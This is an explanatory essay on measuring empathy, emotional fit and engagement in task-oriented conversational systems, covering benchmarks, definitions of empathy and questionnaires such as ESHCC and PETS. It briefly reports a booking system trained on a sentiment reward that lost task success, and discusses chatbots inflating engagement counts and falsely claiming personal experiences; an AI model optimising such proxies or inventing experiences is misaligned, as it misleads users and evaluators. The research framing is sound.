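# Measuring whether a task-oriented conversational system's emotional expression is appropriate

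## What does it mean to evaluate the social side of a task-oriented system?

A task-oriented system is a conversational system that people use to get a specific thing done, such as booking a flight or returning a pair of shoes. Trains, an early example from the 1990s, recommended rail journeys to people who asked for help with booking. Current systems often run on a large language model that talks to the customer and looks up or changes records in the company's database. For a booking system, the task goal is to get the booking right. The system also has social goals, which concern how it treats the user and how the user feels during the conversation. These include showing empathy and using a tone that suits the user's situation.

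Research on human conversation similarly distinguishes transactional talk from social talk. In *What Makes a Good Conversation?*, Clark, Doyle and colleagues (2019) describe transactional talk as talk in which people with clearly defined roles pursue a practical goal they both know, and which succeeds when they reach that goal. Social talk builds or maintains a relationship. The two often overlap, as when a ticket clerk says "sorry to hear that" while typing.

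Engineers nonetheless built two families of system. The social family descends from ELIZA, a 1966 program that parodied a psychotherapist, and its makers have mostly judged success by whether the user keeps talking. In *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems*, Cercas Curry, Hastie and Rieser (2017) called these systems notoriously hard to evaluate because social dialogue has no clear measure of task success. Emotional support has the same problem. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that comfort people, defines no end point that a conversation must reach.

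### How benchmarks check the task

Whether a system completed its task can often be checked against a record. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests a system by having it serve a language model that plays the customer of an airline or a shop. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that correct service would have produced, and searches the system's messages for required facts such as a refund amount. The system scores one if both checks pass and zero otherwise. For this scoring to work, the designers had to write each customer's instructions so that only one outcome was possible.

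One of these simulated customers, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, Davis prefers whichever saves more money. The instructions add that Davis is "in debt and sad today". The system passes if it processes the right return and states two sums of money, whether it treats Davis kindly or coldly. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score may not guarantee success even on the practical side, since a system that issues the return without asking for confirmation breaks the shop's policy and still passes.

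*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build working agents, still uses this scoring method, reusing 50 airline cases from the successor to τ-bench with the reward unchanged. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 35 percent of the airline tasks, but in 2026 Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reported that leading models routinely score above 80 percent on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. As more systems get the booking right, more of the remaining differences between them are in things the database doesn't record.

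In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) try to measure part of the social side. Their benchmark has 2,500 simulated complaints, and a language model scores each conversation from 1 to 5 on how the system treated the customer, how it ran the process and how suitable the outcome was. On airline complaints, GPT-5 averaged 3.82 for outcome and 3.31 for treatment, and the other models also scored higher on outcome. The gap might partly reflect a stricter standard for treatment, since a 3 on one scale may not mean the work was as good as a 3 on the other. But a check of the database would not have measured treatment at all.

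Suppose an airline cancels the flight of a traveller who is on the way to a funeral. The traveller explains this to the airline's system and asks for a flight that arrives in time. Consider four replies:

- Reply A books a suitable flight and does not acknowledge the loss.
- Reply B gives one sentence of condolence and makes the same booking.
- Reply C gives a paragraph of condolence and makes the same booking.
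- Reply D gives one sentence of condolence and books the wrong day.

A τ-bench-style check passes A, B and C and fails D, but it cannot rank the first three. Someone who judged only the condolences would rate B and D equally, although D's traveller misses the funeral. Sensible people will disagree about A, B and C, because the long condolence might comfort one traveller and irritate another who is in a hurry.

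### Whether the social side counts in its own right

Clavel, Labeau and Cassell (2022), in *Socio-conversational systems*, argue that research on the two families should come together. Much of their evidence comes from relationships between people. Children learn better alongside friends, doctors who form a bond with their patients enrol more of them in studies, and salespeople sell more to customers who feel close to them. A bond with a booking system may not work the same way. They also argue, more convincingly, that every conversation has a social dimension, whether or not the designer planned for one. They do not want every system to make small talk. Some leaders who met a conversational system at the World Economic Forum only wanted information from it, and they warn against replies that are always empathetic. Yet they find it difficult to think of a system that should be unable to respond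 to frustration.

Interviews by Clark and colleagues point the other way. The 17 participants, students and staff from a university community, said they valued trust, active listening and humour in conversation. But when discussing artificial agents, they described those qualities in almost purely functional terms and questioned why anyone would want a bond with what they saw as a tool. The sample is small and the interviews predate today's language models. Even a traveller who wants no relationship with an airline's software can also find it jarring when a reply ignores a mention of a death.

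In customer service, the social side has a more practical role. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, builds on earlier research in which performance depends on emotional labour as well as on solving problems. Emotional labour here means that workers manage how they communicate to keep rapport and contain a customer's frustration. Negative emotion adds to the workload and can reinforce itself as a chat goes on.

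Clavel, Labeau and Cassell raise, but do not settle, the question of how to evaluate the social side. Evaluators could treat it as serving the task and measure only how well the system does the task. B's condolence would then count only if it helped with the rebooking, perhaps by calming the traveller enough to find the reservation number, and A and B would tie if both secured the seat. Or evaluators could judge the social and task sides both independently and jointly, in which case B could beat A on identical bookings. They think the choice depends on what the system is for.

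Some recent benchmark designers have taken the second approach, at least in keeping separate scores. In *MTVA-Bench*, Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) test the language models inside telephone agents, and one of their two language-model judges rates how the call went without knowing what the task was. They separate the scores because a good result on one can hide a bad result on the other. As in reply D, "A polished apology can distract from a failed booking."

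An experiment by Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, shows the danger of watching only one number. They trained a booking system with a reward for positive emotion in a simulated user and no reward for finishing the task. Compared with a version without emotional components, the user's average sentiment rose from 0.327 to 0.404, on a scale from −1 to 1, while task success fell from 54.4 to 49.0 percent. With a different underlying language model, the same training raised both figures, so the two goals do not always conflict. But nobody could have known which case they were in from the sentiment score alone. (How to combine two such scores, once an evaluator has them, is a further problem.)

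### From an abstract quality to a number

Someone has to infer empathy from the words and times in a message log. Psychologists call an abstract quality like empathy a construct. To measure one, researchers first need an operationalisation, which is a definition of the construct in measurable terms, and then a measure. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of user satisfaction, which can be operationalised as whether the system met the user's expectations and measured with a survey.

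In the funeral example, the construct might be perceived empathy, meaning how empathic the system seems to the traveller. A researcher could operationalise it as the traveller's sense that the system understood the situation, and measure that by asking the traveller to agree or disagree with one statement. Part of the construct can be lost at each step. For example, the traveller may feel that the system fully understood the situation, including the deadline, but did not care. Several measures usually cover more of a construct than one does, though Braggaar and colleagues point out that they may all miss part of it. Empathy is an especially difficult construct to start from because researchers define it differently.

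Feng and colleagues also use "sentiment" for two quite different measures. In simulations, a program estimates the simulated user's emotion at every turn, scores it as positive, neutral or negative, and averages the scores. In studies with real people, each person answers a single question after the conversation, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. This rating is a person's own report, but because it is given only once, at the end, the outcome may affect how they rate the whole conversation. The simulated score reflects every turn but includes no one's own report of how they feel, and Feng and colleagues caution against reading it as a complete measure of human emotion.

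### Who judges, and in what form

User ratings are one of three sources of evidence about the social side. They come from the person who had the conversation, and nobody else has direct access to how that person felt. Feng and colleagues collected between 86 and 99 valid ratings for each of three systems from paid online workers. Their full system averaged 4.22 for sentiment, against 4.05 for a simpler version without the emotional components and 3.86 for an older system. They report statistical significance only for the comparison with the older system. The workers were carrying out assigned goals, so none had a real need at stake, such as getting to a funeral. Users also judge from what they know at the time. D's traveller might rate the system highly before noticing that the date on the ticket is wrong.

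Observer ratings come from people who only read, heard or watched the exchange. They are convenient because many observers can judge the same reply and researchers can compare their ratings, but observers have to guess at the user's feelings. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) uses a language model to pick which of two dialogues would have satisfied the user more, and describes the result as an observer's judgement of presumed satisfaction because no real user with the personality in question rated anything.

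Behavioural traces are the records people leave in the logs, such as the number of turns, the time they took and the point at which they gave up. They are easy to count but harder to interpret, because a short chat may mean quick service or a customer who walked away. Braggaar and colleagues give the example of the escalation rate, the share of chats that a system hands over to a human employee. Customers who leave in disgust before a handover do not count as escalations, so a low rate may not mean that the chatbot is effective, though companies often treat it as a sign that it is.

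The form of the answer also matters. On a Likert scale, people choose among graded steps, often from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". A slider lets them mark any point along a line, which allows finer distinctions than they may be able to make consistently. In a pairwise choice, they see two replies or conversations and pick the better one. This suits close comparisons such as B against C, but it only ranks the two, so one is preferred even if both are bad. It also doesn't show what people based their choice on. In the persona study, the judge was told to ignore task success, not to favour shorter dialogues and not to treat the scripted "thanks a lot" at the end as a sign of satisfaction, since any of these could otherwise have decided the choice.

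### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. For a questionnaire with several items, researchers usually look first at internal consistency, which is whether people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others meant to measure the same construct. If travellers who say that the system cared about them are no more likely than others to say that it understood them, the two items probably should not go into one score. Researchers cannot check internal consistency when a questionnaire has only one item. Very high consistency is not a good sign if the items just repeat one another in different words.

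When several raters judge a system's replies, it matters whether they agree more often than they would by chance. Two people who call nearly every reply "appropriate" will match most of the time even if neither reads closely. In a study by Braggaar and colleagues, two annotators independently decided whether to keep or discard 64 papers and differed on 13, so they agreed on about 80 percent. Kappa, a statistic that allows for chance, was only 0.491, which Braggaar and colleagues call moderate agreement. The figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly 60 percent of the papers, so the annotators covered about half the distance from there to perfect agreement. They had a written flowchart to follow, and judging the tone of a condolence is unlikely to be easier than sorting papers that way.

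Validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is supposed to capture. Even perfect agreement among observers does not show which construct their ratings capture. For example, observers might all judge reply C the most empathic simply because it contains the most condolence. That result could be sound as a measure of expressed empathy, meaning what the system says or does to convey empathy, but quite wrong as a measure of emotional fit, which depends on whether the kind, strength and timing of the emotion suit the person and the occasion.

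### What researchers have measured so far

Braggaar and colleagues provide the broadest review of how researchers evaluate task-oriented systems. Although it was published in 2026, its systematic search ended in December 2021, before large language models became dominant in the field. They selected 122 studies from 3,800 search results and found 109 distinct constructs in them. Satisfaction and correctness each occurred at least 20 times, and quality and efficiency 16 times each. Surveys and ratings were by far the most common approach, used in 81 papers.

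Satisfaction comes closest to the social side, and researchers measured it only by asking people. Some used four or six items, while others asked a single question, such as how satisfied the user was on a scale from 0 to 5. A single question cannot separate the parts of the experience. If the traveller who received reply B answers 5, the rating may reflect the seat, the sentence of condolence, or both. The authors also found that few studies defined the constructs they measured and that hardly any offered evidence that their measures were valid.

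Empathy is not among the ten most frequent constructs in the review, but the way papers were selected means the review cannot show whether emotional measures were rare or common. The first round of screening removed papers with key phrases such as "spoken", "open-domain" and "emotion", on the assumption that they dealt with other kinds of system, like social agents, or with other aspects of a system. This could easily have excluded a study of how a booking system should answer a grieving customer.

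## What do empathy, emotional fit and engagement mean?

Anyone rating the condolences in the funeral example first has to decide which quality to rate. Empathy is the usual choice, but scholars have disagreed about its meaning for most of the word's history. The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word into English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, or "feeling into", which then mostly meant projecting oneself into a painting or sculpture. In 1935 the psychoanalyst Theodor Reik complained that the concept "has come to mean so much that it is beginning to mean nothing". Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, date the word's present sense, roughly imagining oneself in another person's position, to the late 1940s.

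### Feeling and understanding

Psychologists usually divide empathy into an affective and a cognitive component. Affective empathy is feeling an emotion in response to another person's emotion or situation. Cognitive empathy is understanding what the other person feels, with or without sharing the feeling. Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Empathy*, examined 43 definitions and found eight based only on the affective component, six based only on the cognitive one, and 17 that include both. There is some evidence that the two components can vary independently. Autistic people often appear to have difficulty with cognitive empathy but average affective empathy, and psychopathic people show the reverse.

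*Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems* (Concannon and Tomalin, 2023) contrasts two definitions of empathy. The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues describe empathic concern as a "whole constellation" of feelings, including sympathy, tenderness, sorrow and grief. Mohammadreza Hojat, who studies empathy in doctors, defines empathy as mainly cognitive. In his definition, it involves understanding the patient's experiences and concerns, being able to communicate that understanding, and intending to help. Hojat wanted to separate empathy from sympathy, which Batson includes. The two definitions conflict slightly less directly than they seem to, because Batson was defining "empathic concern" and not everything that people call empathy.

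The choice of definition changes which reply to the traveller counts as empathic. If empathy consists of feelings such as sorrow, B, C and D express it, C perhaps most of all, and A doesn't. Under Hojat's definition, D does badly because it books the wrong day, which shows no grasp of the traveller's most urgent concern. A does better than its silence about the death would suggest, since it gets the traveller there in time, but it doesn't communicate any understanding. Adding "this lands three hours before the service" would communicate some understanding without expressing sorrow.

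Researchers also disagree about whether sympathy is part of empathy. Cuff and colleagues want to reserve "empathy" for feeling *as* another person does, so that their sadness makes you sad, and to use "sympathy" for feeling *for* them, which produces concern. Eleven of the 43 definitions they review merge the two or leave the difference unclear. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, instead treat sympathy as a form of emotional empathy. Whether "I'm so sorry for your loss" expresses empathy therefore depends on the definition. Howcroft and colleagues cite a study in which patients described sympathy as shallow, obligatory and unhelpful, though they add that bereaved families have valued personalised sympathy cards.

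Cuff and colleagues define empathy as an emotional response shaped by understanding another person's emotion and knowing that the emotion began with that person. They leave out behaviour because a person can feel empathy and do nothing, for instance when helping would be dangerous. Nobody could find empathy in any of the four replies under that definition, because a message log contains only behaviour.

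### One quality or several

Researchers often respond to this variety by calling empathy multidimensional. Batson (2011), in *These Things Called Empathy*, argues instead that people apply the word to more than half a dozen phenomena that are related but are not components of a single thing. This distinction affects how to interpret a questionnaire's total score. Averaging understanding and concern at least describes how much of a quality there is if both are parts of that quality, but it's hard to say what the average describes if they only share a name. A system that understands the traveller's problem and shows no concern could get the same score as one that shows great concern and misunderstands the problem.

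Hall and Schwartz (2019), in *Empathy present and future*, reviewed how researchers defined and measured empathy in more than 400 articles between 2001 and 2017. According to their summary essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, some researchers defined empathy by a single element, others by five or six, and some not at all. Almost half the time, the definition did not fully match the measure. Hall and Schwartz therefore advise researchers, for many purposes, to avoid the word and name what they are actually measuring. *Empathy AI in healthcare* gives similar advice, citing nodding and asking follow-up questions as examples of behaviour specific enough to study.

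For the funeral replies, more specific labels might be "acknowledges the death" and "tells the traveller that the flight arrives before the service". Two observers would probably agree on both. These labels don't cover whether the traveller felt understood, which a company might reasonably care about more than either behaviour. But the company could give that quality its own label, "feeling understood", and ask about it directly.

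Asking users whether a system was "empathic" doesn't solve this problem, because the public agrees on what empathy means no more than researchers do. In a later SPSP essay, Hall, Duong and Schwartz describe asking more than 500 people what empathy meant to them. The most common answers were taking another's perspective, sharing emotions and behaving kindly. A sizeable minority mentioned connecting and bonding with people, which researchers seldom include. Participants also rated how well particular behaviours matched their own idea of empathy. Those who accepted one kind of behaviour were only slightly more likely to accept another, although people who accepted perspective-taking also tended to accept reading people accurately. Two travellers could notice the same things about reply A, yet one might rate its empathy 2 and the other 4.

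Language technology researchers have often not said which meaning of empathy they intend. Lahnala and colleagues classified 48 papers, most of them from computational linguistics. Eight didn't define empathy, ten implied a definition only through the description of the task or system, and another ten gave a vague one. The most common evaluation method, used in 19 papers, was a single label or rating that covered only the emotional side of empathy. Only eight papers used several items covering both sides. Even researchers who started with a careful, many-sided definition often focused on emotion in their evaluations. In much of this research, empathy loosely means that a system should understand the user's feelings and "respond appropriately", but Lahnala and colleagues object that nobody has specified what makes a response appropriate.

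Their review predates ChatGPT, and research on empathy has grown quickly since. Howcroft and colleagues found 42 submissions in 2020 and 328 in 2025 that mention empathy in the title or abstract on a major preprint archive. They still consider the term's use inconsistent in 2026, at least in research on AI in health care, and are reviewing how researchers there define and measure it. They plan to exclude studies that rate a system's output for "empathy" without defining it or describing the behaviour involved.

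### What a system has, shows and seems to have

Concannon and Tomalin separate perceived empathy from inherent empathy, which is a person's actual capacity for empathy. Nobody can observe inherent empathy directly, even in people. Brain scans and other physical tests are not yet reliable or comprehensive enough for widespread use, so researchers infer inherent empathy from people's judgements, which can be wrong. For example, some psychopathic people are good at appearing empathic.

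The inference is even weaker for software. Concannon and Tomalin argue that current systems reproduce patterns from human conversation without the body or the emotional development through which people acquire empathy. Asking the system does not help. When they asked BlenderBot 3, a 2022 chatbot, whether it was empathetic, it answered "Well of course", but its makers may have trained it to answer such questions positively. Even if software could feel for a grieving traveller, no existing instrument would detect the feeling.

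Evaluators are left with expressed empathy, which appears in the words, and perceived empathy, which users and observers can report. Howcroft and colleagues use "artificial empathy" for the outward expression and "computational empathy" for the processing that produces it. This vocabulary isn't settled either. Concannon and Tomalin point out that some roboticists use "artificial empathy" for a capacity they hope robots will actually acquire.

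Expressed and perceived empathy do not always rise together. In *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, Xu and Jiang (2024) studied about 1,800 customer-support conversations with human staff. Raters took one message from each and marked whether it expressed any of 16 intentions, such as apologising or explaining. They also rated how sympathetic and how helpful the message seemed, from 1 to 5. Messages that expressed sympathy averaged 3.48 for perceived sympathy, against 3.04 for the rest, while their helpfulness ratings were almost identical. Messages that apologised averaged 3.12 for perceived sympathy, against 3.07 for those that didn't. Messages that explained something were rated more helpful but not more sympathetic. The raters were observers, and staff probably apologised more when things had gone wrong, so the figures don't show what an apology does to a customer.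 They do show that counting apologies would have been a poor measure of how sympathetic the staff seemed.

Unclear instructions can lead some annotators to rate inherent empathy and others to rate perceived empathy. Concannon and Tomalin discuss a 2022 study in which annotators had to judge whether the speaker of a reply "understands the feelings of others and fully manifests it". An annotator who believes that software cannot understand anything might give every reply a low score, however kind it seems. Another might rate only the wording.

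### The credibility fallacy

A system can also undermine the impression of empathy by referring to experiences it cannot have had. Concannon and Tomalin call this a credibility fallacy and define it partly by its effect on the listener, who thinks "but I know with certainty that can't be true!" Their example is a user who can't sleep. The system can suggest camomile tea because "some people say it can help" without any obvious problem, but if it recommends the tea because "it often helps me when I can't sleep", most users will know that this cannot be true.

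In the funeral example, "I lost my own mother last year, so I know how hard this is" would be a clear credibility fallacy. "I'm sorry for your loss" is harder to classify. Most people probably hear it as a convention, like "thank you for waiting", and do not wonder whether the software feels sorrow. A traveller who takes it as a report of a feeling might react as they would to the invented bereavement, so the same sentence could be a credibility fallacy for one user and ordinary politeness for another.

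Concannon and Tomalin expect such statements to reduce perceived empathy and to trivialise what the user is going through. They base this on research into human conversation and did not test it with chatbots. The most closely related experiments had mixed results. *An Interactional Account of Empathy in Human-Machine Communication* (Concannon, Roberts and Tomalin, 2023) describes one in which people rated mental-health messages less favourably when they believed software had written them, even when the words were identical. One possible reason is that the empathy seemed inauthentic, for instance where a message mentioned having had an eating disorder. In another experiment, observers found a chatbot and a human equally supportive. These experiments varied who had supposedly written a message, rather than comparing statements like the two about camomile tea.

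### Emotional fit

Emotional fit depends on the kind, strength and timing of the emotion, and also on whether it seems sincere, suits the system's role and follows the user's cultural norms. A reply may fit in some of these respects but not others.

Lahnala and colleagues question the common assumption in language technology that a system should express the user's own emotion, or at least one that is equally positive or negative. They cite a study in which empathetic listeners often answered sadness and anger with questions instead of a matching or opposite emotion. A traveller who is furious about the cancelled flight presumably doesn't want a furious reply. The definitions of empathy that Cuff and colleagues collected also disagree on whether an empathic emotion should match the other person's emotion or their situation. These differ if the traveller jokes about the funeral, because the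 joke is lighthearted but the situation is sad.

Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, measured emotional intensity automatically, using a word list that rates about 10,000 terms from 0 to 1. They scored each message by its most intense word and treated a smaller gap between the user's message and the reply as better. This assumes that the reply should match the user's intensity. A traveller who mentions the funeral in flat, practical words may want a practical answer, or may be holding back and welcome some warmth. The method also cannot distinguish replies B and C if the long condolence and the short one share their strongest word.

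People time their emotional responses carefully in conversation. Concannon and colleagues describe research in which listeners who hear surprising news hold back their surprise until the speaker has finished. They also describe research on medical consultations, where patients rarely state an emotion outright and more often mention an event that implies one. A perceptive doctor then invites them to say more. The traveller also implies an emotion by explaining the reason for the journey. A condolence fits naturally right after that explanation, but might seem like an afterthought if it comes six messages later, below the booking reference.

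Sincerity depends partly on avoiding credibility fallacies, but a true statement can also seem insincere if the system says it to everyone. Lee and colleagues imagine a program that can only answer "I'm happy to hear that" or "I'm sorry to hear that". Judges who each saw one exchange would always find it empathetic, and only someone who read several replies would notice the repetition. Lee and colleagues examined nine real systems and found that many repeated themselves.

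The same words can also suit one role and not another. Xu and Jiang observe that a clarifying question may seem empathetic from a therapist but neutral in customer service. Concannon and colleagues review research in which friends retelling each other's troubles stressed the emotional parts, while people helping to resolve a dispute played them down to move the discussion on. An airline's booking system is arguably closer to the dispute case, which would favour B over C.

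*Making the case for audience design in conversational AI* (Dippold, 2022) retells a well-known example of differing cultural norms, from a staff canteen at Heathrow airport in the 1970s. Indian and Pakistani staff offered gravy by saying "Gravy" with a falling intonation. Customers and supervisors heard a blunt statement instead of an offer and thought the staff rude. The example concerns politeness more than emotion, and text has no intonation, but people may also react differently to the length and directness of a written condolence, depending on what they are used to.

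Because fit depends on more than the words, raters can agree about the emotion in a reply but disagree about whether it is appropriate. Suppose two observers read reply C and both label it as strong sorrow. One thinks a death deserves at least a paragraph, while the other thinks an airline's software shouldn't write one. Training them to recognise emotions better would not resolve this disagreement.

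Some indirect evidence points to this kind of split. Concannon and colleagues report a 2019 study by Urakami and others in which people's ratings of statements expressing feelings varied widely, although the emotion in such statements is seldom in doubt. People were more accepting of a system that showed interest or understood the situation than of one that expressed its own feelings or claimed to know the user's. The study measured how positively people viewed the statements, so it does not separate fit from liking.

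### Users who want different things

Dippold's own study shows how much users of a single system can differ. Dippold used interviews and a questionnaire to gather comments from people who tried Asa, a WhatsApp chatbot that books medical appointments, in a simulated setting. One user found the booking dialogue robotic and objected to the phrase "Please choose", preferring something closer to a person asking "can you". Another valued speed and having a written record: "boom and then I have my appointment". A third praised Asa's speed and convenience but missed the small talk that would have made people feel welcome.

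The conversations also differed. Miriam (a pseudonym) greeted Asa and made polite, indirect requests, and mostly kept doing so when Asa misunderstood. John (also a pseudonym) typed single words such as "Schedule" and "Morning". Both belonged to the group who answered an anonymous questionnaire, so Dippold could not match their answers to their conversations to check whether Miriam wanted warmth and John wanted efficiency.

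Efficiency and personal treatment sometimes overlapped. One user complained that Asa "ignored my question completely and it made me agitated", which describes both a service failure and a social slight. Another cancelled an appointment, chose "concerns regarding the appointment" as the reason, and got no response to the concern. The task was complete, but the user said the lack of response might leave a worried patient unsure where to turn. Something similar happens to the traveller in reply A.

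Most of the interviewees were students and nearly half of those who answered the questionnaire were under 25, so the data cannot show how common each preference is, and Dippold uses them only to develop theory. Even so, they reveal a weakness in averages. If half of all travellers rate reply C 5 for fit and the other half rate it 1, its mean is 3, the same as for a reply that everyone rates 3. An airline that saw only the mean would not know that it could please many customers by adapting the reply to the person.

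### Engagement

In discussions of chatbots, "engagement" normally means the user's involvement in the conversation, such as attention and interest. Xu and Jiang use it to mean how involved the *speaker* seems to the listener, which is one of their four aspects of perceived empathy. In a service conversation, that speaker is the member of staff or the system. The traveller may be intensely involved because so much depends on the flight, while the system seems to be barely paying attention. "Engagement" can also mean how long people use a system, which is much easier to record than either kind of involvement.

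XiaoIce shows what can go wrong when these meanings are confused. Microsoft launched this social chatbot in China in 2014, and it reached more than 660 million users. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) define empathy as understanding or feeling what another person is experiencing from within that person's frame of reference. They then propose a test in which a person divides time between human and machine companions. If the person enjoys the machine's companionship, they write, "we can call the machine 'empathetic'". They measure XiaoIce's success by its number of active users and its average conversation turns per session, which was 23.

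Concannon and Tomalin object that measuring empathy by the number of conversation turns confuses it with engagement. Someone can play a computer game all day without the game being empathetic. In studies they cite, high-school students had longer chatbot conversations than university students or staff, and disagreement made dialogues longer. A designer could probably raise the count by making the system ask more questions. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) presents long sessions, including one in China with 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours, as evidence of the chatbot's value in people's daily lives. The turn count alone can't show whether that user was comforted or kept talking for another reason, such as loneliness or wanting to set a record.

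Zhou and colleagues present turns per session as a measure of long-term engagement and don't say that it measures empathy. The confusion is clearest in their companionship test, which uses enjoyment as a proxy for understanding. They also anticipated that bland replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" could inflate the count by prolonging a conversation, but they argue that people will not return to a chatbot that keeps giving them. They therefore average over millions of users and periods of one to six months. For a companion with no task to finish, continued use is at least some evidence that people get something from it, and measuring it doesn't require a questionnaire.

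Averaging over months does not entirely solve the problem. If bored users leave, their short sessions disappear from the later data and the average may rise. The number of active users would fall, which is a good reason to report both. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) points to a more direct measure, the number of sessions per user. In other information systems, this indicates long-term engagement, while turns per session is only a short-term signal.

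For a task-oriented system the turn count is much harder to defend. Zhou and colleagues themselves note that adding practical skills to XiaoIce often shortened conversations at first, because users got things done faster. They expected those skills to strengthen the relationship in the long run, but a traveller may use an airline's system once a year. Of the four funeral replies, D would probably produce the longest conversation, since the traveller has to come back and get the date corrected. (A later section covers questionnaires that ask users about their involvement.)

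### When two studies both report "empathy"

Suppose two teams each publish an empathy score for the four replies. One team asks observers a single question about how much sorrow or concern each reply expresses. C comes first, B and D tie, and A comes last. The other team averages the four ratings that Xu and Jiang use for perceived empathy. These include helpfulness, because customers come to a service conversation with a problem to solve, so D loses points for the wrong day and A may overtake it.

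The two teams measured different things, so they could both be right about D, even though their summaries seem to contradict each other. A false agreement would be harder to spot. If both teams had given D the same score, a reader might take the second study as confirmation of the first, although it tested something else. To tell whether such results can be compared, a reader needs the definition each team used, the exact question it asked and who answered it. Many of the papers that Lahnala and colleagues examined don't give the definition.

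## Which questionnaires ask users how empathic a system seemed?

To ask users how empathic a system seemed, researchers mostly reworded questionnaires that psychologists had written about people. In 2024, a team in Munich and Innsbruck published the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS), which they wrote specifically for technology and tested on hundreds of people.

### Questionnaires borrowed from people

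People describe themselves in the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (28 items) and the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire (16 items). One item in the Index reads "Other people's misfortunes do not usually disturb me a great deal". A booking system's answer would be no better evidence than BlenderBot 3's claim to be empathetic. Changing "me" to "the system" so that users can rate it doesn't help much either, since a traveller who has exchanged six messages with an airline's software can't know how it usually responds to misfortune. The Index also covers the tendency to identify with fictional characters, and the Toronto questionnaire covers bodily arousal in sympathy with others. One team adapted the Toronto questionnaire to rate an animated character, but Concannon and Tomalin point out that the team's paper doesn't include the altered questions, so nobody else can check or reuse them.

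The Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure comes closer because patients use it to rate their doctor. But one item is about whether the doctor was really listening, and it gives not looking at the notes or computer as a sign of listening. That sign doesn't suit a booking system, which has no gaze and spends most of its time looking up information.

Observers, not patients, fill in the Therapist Empathy Scale. Its nine items rely partly on how the therapist sounds, for example whether the voice has "a soft resonance", which doesn't apply to a text chat. Therapists also score higher for helping clients explore their emotions, which is less reasonable to expect of an airline's chatbot.

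The Robot's Perceived Empathy scale (RoPE), from 2019, has 18 items about how well a robot understands and responds to the user. Its developers drew the items from an exploratory workshop. In a later questionnaire based on RoPE, users rate statements such as "The artificial agent/robot comforts me when I am upset" from −3 to 3. Another statement describes the robot's "appearance/audio" as pleasant, good and inviting. Concannon and Tomalin ask whether this means anything more than that the audio signal is clear.

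They propose their own scale, the Empathy Scale for Human–Computer Communication (ESHCC), which adapts the therapist scale for observers reading a transcript. They removed the references to voice and gesture, and worded most items to ask what the system "seems" to do, so that observers don't have to decide whether software really understands. They also added a tenth item to the original nine, on avoiding credibility fallacies, such as a system claiming to have lost a parent. Observers rate each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extensively").

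Concannon and Tomalin prefer observers' ratings because modern systems rarely give the same reply twice. Only one person can therefore rate a given conversation as its user, but any number of people can rate its transcript. The PETS paper favors users' ratings, citing research in which clients' ratings of empathy did better than observers', though that research was about psychotherapy.

Some ESHCC items are still awkward for a task-oriented system. The responsiveness item gives higher scores to a system that follows the user's lead instead of steering towards "its own agenda or interests", but a booking system has to ask for dates and names even when the user would rather talk about something else. Concannon and Tomalin do not claim that a 7 on every item is the ideal. They published the scale without a validation study and called such a study the obvious next step. In 2024 the PETS team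 noted that the scale still lacked one.

### From 100 statements to ten

Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, started from interviews rather than an existing definition of empathy, because they thought people might have a different idea of empathy in a machine than in a person. They interviewed 18 experts for about 45 minutes each and turned the answers into 100 statements. On average, the experts rated their own knowledge of human–computer interaction at 4.1 out of 5, but their knowledge of empathy theory and measurement at only 2.4.

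Eight other experts then rated how relevant each statement was to a questionnaire about perceived empathy. The team dropped 55 statements that four or fewer of them considered relevant. A focus group of six, including two of the developers, cut nine more and added two reworded ones, leaving 38.

Next, 324 people recruited online each read or listened to one of 18 short scenarios and imagined being the user. The scenarios came in pairs, one with an empathic system and one with a purely functional one. In one pair, the first scenario has a robot comforting a nervous patient in a doctor's waiting room, and the second has a digital kiosk that provides health information and collects data for the appointment. Participants rated the 38 statements on sliders from 0 to 100. With scores for the negative statements reversed, the empathic systems averaged 67.4 and the functional ones 33.9.

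To decide which statements to keep, the team used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If people who agree that a system understood their goals also tend to agree that it understood their needs, the analysis treats both answers as partly the result of one unobserved quality, called a factor. In the simplest version,

answer = loading × factor + everything else

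where the loading is how strongly the item depends on the factor. When all the quantities are on a standard scale, the model predicts that two items on one factor will correlate by the product of their loadings. In the final PETS model, "understood my goals" has a loading of 0.81 and "understood my needs" 0.94, so their predicted correlation is 0.81 × 0.94, or about 0.76. For items on different factors, the correlation between the factors (0.84 in PETS) also enters the product. "Considered my mental state" has a loading of 0.88 on the other factor, so its predicted correlation with "understood my goals" is 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.81, or about 0.60.

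Schmidmaier and colleagues removed 12 items, mostly because the answers were lopsided or nearly duplicated those to other items. They then ran an exploratory factor analysis on the remaining 26, which means they didn't specify in advance which items belonged together. The analysis suggested two factors. To shorten the scale, they kept only the 12 items with a loading of at least 0.75 on one factor.

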